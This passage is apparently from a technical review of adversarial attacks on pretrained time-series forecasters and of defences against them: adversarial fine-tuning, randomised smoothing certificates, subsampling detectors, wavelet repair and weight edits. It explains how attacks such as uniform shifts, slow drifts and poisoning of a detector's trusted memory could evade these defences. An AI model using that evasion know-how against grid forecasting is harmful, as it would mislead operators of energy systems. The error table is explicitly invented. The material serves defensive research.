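Because the method changes only the middle patterns, the model can still follow a real change in trend. However, this also leaves the model untrained against a forged drift, which would belong mostly to the strongest patterns. Tang and colleagues designed the method to reduce overfitting, and they report better forecasts on ten datasets with four pretrained models. The accuracy results are encouraging, but a model that learns to ignore changes from one fixed generator can still be vulnerable to a new PGD search.

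### Testing whether a defence transfers

Showing that robustness transfers requires at least four versions of a model. The errors in the table are invented NMAE values for traffic data, and the attacker runs a new search against each version.

| Version | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on electricity | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on electricity | 0.14 | 0.40 |
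| Adversarial fine-tuning on traffic | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Training on electricity achieves (0.90 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 83% of the improvement that training on traffic does. But ordinary fine-tuning on electricity already lowers the error by 0.10, so only 0.40 of the 0.50 reduction comes from the adversarial part. The clean error has also risen by 40%, which affects the operator every day, with or without an attacker.

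RED would not reveal a loss of accuracy on clean data. If fine-tuning doubled TimesFM's clean error on electricity and left its error under PGD unchanged, RED would fall from 27 to 13 even though the model had only got worse. A defence for TimesFM should also beat a simple range check on the forecast.

Testing whether a defence carries over to a new domain requires training and test domains that are clearly different. Electricity load and transformer readings are both energy data, so transfer between them is weaker evidence than transfer from electricity load to hospital admissions. The tester should hold out several whole domains and report the worst result as well as the average. The held-out data must not be used to choose the training settings.

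The attack at test time should be stronger than the one used in training. If training used ten PGD steps with ε = 0.25, the tester could run every attack used on an undefended model and raise ε to 0.5 and 1. If the defence reduces error only against the ten-step attack, the improvement may come from gradient masking. Robustness usually declines when perturbations exceed the training budget, so an operator needs to know whether it declines slowly or collapses. The tester could also vary the share of readings altered and the context length to check whether the model has learned to distrust one particular stretch of its input.

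### Smoothed forecasts and certificates

Adversarial fine-tuning does not guarantee robustness, because a better search may always find a more damaging input. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee but reduces accuracy somewhat. Yoon, Park and colleagues extended it from classification to probabilistic forecasting in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), and Linbo Liu and colleagues extended it to forecasts of several related series in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2023).

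In one version, the operator makes many copies of the input window, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, runs the model on each copy, and uses the median forecast. A change to the input then moves the median only within limits that the operator can calculate. Let q_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the noisy forecasts for one hour fall. For any change δ,

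$$q_{\Phi(-d)}(x) \;\le\; q_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(d)}(x), \qquad d = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. These limits are the certificate. They work in both directions, so an operator who has received a possibly altered window can calculate the range in which the median for the true window must lie.

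Suppose σ is 50 megawatts. If an attacker can change one reading by 12.5 megawatts, then d = 0.25, and the median forecast under attack must lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the noisy forecasts. If the attacker can change all 128 readings by 12.5 megawatts each, the total change has a Euclidean length of 141 megawatts, so d = 2.83 and the range runs from the 0.23rd percentile to the 99.77th.

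The width of the certified range in megawatts depends on the forecaster. With noise of 50 megawatts on every reading, the averaging forecaster's forecasts have a standard deviation of 4.4 megawatts, because most of the noise cancels out. The certified bound on the forecast's movement is then 12.5 megawatts, which is exactly the worst case. A forecaster that repeats the last reading passes on all the noise, so its bound is 141 megawatts, although no permitted attack can move its forecast by more than 12.5. This second bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because it covers attacks that put the whole Euclidean length into one reading, which the limit of 12.5 megawatts forbids.

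A certificate limits how far an attack can move the forecast, but the clean forecast may already be wrong. If it is 60 megawatts too low and the certificate allows another 10, the operator could be short by 70. The guarantee also fails if the attacker's changes exceed the assumed length, which freezing a meter at the evening peak for 12 hours could easily do.

Shi and colleagues object that smoothing protects only against specific kinds of change, which may not include attacks that exploit the order of readings in energy data. The objection holds for large shifts in time or lost blocks of readings, but not for a slow drift within the length limit, because the certificate covers every pattern of that length or less.

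The noise itself also reduces accuracy. A σ of 50 megawatts is more than the noise that made Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 much less accurate in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Taking the median of many runs would recover some of that accuracy, but not the detail that the noise obscures in the input. Adding less noise would preserve more accuracy but give a weaker certificate.

The number of runs needed depends on the percentile. Among 1,000 noisy copies, only about two forecasts would fall below the 0.23rd percentile, so a reliable estimate would take many thousands of runs for each forecast. Because the operator estimates the percentiles from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The operator must also fix σ in advance, because if the software set it from the variance of each window, the attacker could change the noise level along with the readings, and the formula would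 no longer apply.

Zhang and colleagues listed certified robustness as future work in the May 2025 version of their paper. No robustness certificate for a pretrained forecaster appears to have been published since.

### Detecting altered readings

A detector tries to reject suspicious inputs without changing the model, so it can work with closed services such as TimeGPT. Ma and colleagues' detector relies on attacks transferring poorly within one model. Changes that an attacker fits to the full input window may lose their effect when the model receives only part of it.

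For a window of 128 readings, the detector works as follows:

1. Put the odd-numbered readings in one series of 64 and the even-numbered readings in another.
2. Forecast from each series separately.
3. Measure the correlation between the two forecasts.
4. Reject the window if the correlation is below a threshold.

The detector can also draw random subsamples, such as 60% of the readings, and compare more than two forecasts. Random gaps distort the daily cycle for a model that assumes equal intervals, so forecasts from clean data may agree less, and the operator may have to accept a lower threshold.

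The operator sets the threshold from clean data alone by choosing a false alarm rate, such as 1%, which is about 88 false alarms a year for hourly forecasts. Ma and colleagues either fit a normal distribution to the clean correlations or take the threshold from the sorted values. Correlations can't exceed 1 and probably bunch up near it, so the normal distribution may give the wrong rate. Using the sorted values avoids assuming a normal distribution but requires plenty of data. With 100 independent clean windows, the threshold is the second-lowest correlation, and the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.5%.

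Ma and colleagues report strong detection of both black-box and white-box attacks. They argue that random subsampling also defeats an attacker who knows about the detector, because the attacker can't predict which readings the model will receive. But the attacker doesn't need to predict them, and can instead average the gradient over many random subsamples and look for changes that push all the forecasts in the same direction.

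The uniform shift is one such change, and an attacker needs no search to find it. If the model standardises its input, the shift leaves both the correlation and the distance between the forecasts unchanged, so no threshold can detect it. A slow drift would probably also go undetected, because it affects the odd and even readings almost equally. The detector is better suited to jagged changes, but it may also flag a harmless fault, such as a single false spike in the last reading, because the spike appears in only one of the two series.

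Shi and colleagues combine more kinds of evidence. Their detector computes 100 features of the window and the forecast, divided into six groups. A small network evaluates each group, and a seventh network uses the six outputs to accept or reject the window. For some features, the detector has the model predict the later part of the window from the earlier part, then compares the prediction with the readings already received. Forged recent readings should differ from the prediction, but correct readings should also differ if a factory has just closed.

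Before the seventh network decides, suspicious windows go through up to two more checks, one after smoothing and one after splitting the readings into odd and even. The networks learn from labelled examples of clean and attacked windows, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and delay. Relying on examples of attacks is a weakness compared with Ma and colleagues' detector, which doesn't need them and so can't overfit to them.

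The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 on all three energy datasets against both attacks that Shi and colleagues used. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of attacks caught. Its value depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half the test windows are attacked and precision and recall are both 0.91, the detector raises a false alarm for 9% of clean windows, or almost 800 a year for hourly forecasts. If only one window in 1,000 is attacked in real use, about one alarm in 100 will be real. An operator therefore needs the false alarm rate on clean data, including heatwaves and holidays, more than the F1 score.

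Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, but neither attack they used, DGA or GenIAS (a method for generating realistic anomalies), is designed to exploit that knowledge. An attacker trying to evade the detector could target its memory of trusted data. The detector adds each accepted window to that memory unchanged, so data that drifts slowly enough to be accepted becomes part of the standard for judging later windows.

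The framework also includes a language model that searches device logs for signs of an attack. Given a few examples, it found 77.78% of attack windows in a separate log dataset. This could help investigators after an attack, but it doesn't test whether the forecast was safe to use.

### Repairing and filtering the input

Rejecting a window leaves the operator without a forecast, so Shi and colleagues repair it. They split the readings into wavelets, which are short up-and-down patterns of different lengths, and shrink the strength w of each:

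$$w' = \text{sgn}(w)\,\max(|w| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

The defence removes patterns weaker than a threshold, λ. To choose λ, the software finds a similar clean window in the same customer's history, so the method needs past data that a zero-shot user with a new series may not have.

If an attacker changes two neighbouring readings of 400 megawatts to 412.5 and 387.5, the shortest wavelet has a strength of 25/√2 ≈ 17.7, so a threshold of 20 removes it and restores both readings to 400. But a real rise from 400 to 425 within an hour has the same strength, and the threshold would flatten it to two readings of 412.5. The threshold also fails to remove an attack that adds 12.5 to every reading, because this doesn't change the difference between neighbouring readings.

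The repair reduced the squared difference between the altered and clean inputs by up to 83%. On one of the datasets where DGA made large changes, that difference was 2.52 times the series' own variation before repair. An 83% reduction there would still leave 0.43 times the variation, or a typical error of about 33 megawatts in the operator's load. A forecaster that depends mostly on recent readings could still be badly wrong if the remaining errors fell at the end of the window.

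Speed is less of a problem. Detection and repair together took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at most, under the 16-millisecond limit for some control messages. That limit also covers sending the message, so the slowest case leaves little room. The delay makes no difference for an hourly forecast.

Simpler filters need neither a detector nor a clean reference. Arora (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Common Adversaries*, a master's project, tried four of them on small recurrent forecasters of weather, air pollution and household energy use:

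- Clipping cuts off readings outside a set range.
- A median filter replaces each reading with the middle value among its neighbours.
- Gaussian smoothing replaces it with a weighted average of them.
- Feature squeezing typically rounds readings to coarser steps.

Arora reports that the filters reduced the damage from FGSM and its iterative version without retraining the models. Unlike TimesFM, these models weren't pretrained on many domains, so the result is a reason to test the same filters on TimesFM but doesn't show that they would work there.

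Such a trial should attack the filter and model together, not just the model. A median filter removes an isolated spike but lets a block of equal changes pass. It also works worst at the end of the window, where the forecasters are most sensitive, because the last reading has no later neighbours. Rounding can enlarge a change. If the filter rounds to the nearest 25 megawatts, a reading of 410 becomes 400 but a reading of 415 becomes 425, so a 5-megawatt change becomes a 25-megawatt change.

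Arora also found that the models resisted attacks better with 4-bit weights. As in binarised networks, coarse internal values can mask gradients, which both attacks depend on. Creating adversarial inputs using the full-precision model and testing them on the 4-bit version would help show whether the protection is real.

### Editing the weights

Achar's project on TimesFM 2.5 tries to repair the model itself with one small edit. It first traces which layer turns the altered readings into a bad forecast, then changes a single weight matrix W in that layer. In its simplest form, the edit is

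$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

where k is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads the altered input, and v* is the output that would lead to the clean forecast. The new matrix turns k into exactly v*. Vectors at right angles to k produce the same output as before, so the edit can leave most other forecasts almost unchanged. Achar reports errors below 0.0015 on a measure of such side effects.

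The same property limits the protection, because if k has 1,000 entries, the edit changes nothing in 999 independent directions, and a new attack can use any of them. The edit also needs a known clean forecast as its target, which an operator under attack doesn't have. Achar found that one edit repaired the damage from PGD, FGSM and the repeated version of FGSM at several budgets. Achar takes this as evidence of a structural repair, but all three attacks follow the same gradient, so they may well produce similar input vectors at the edited layer.

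Achar reports large reductions in error but tested only four channels, so the results are preliminary. The next experiment should rerun PGD on the edited weights, from several random starts and on channels not used in the edit. If the error returns to its old level, the edit has blocked one way of attacking the model but not others.
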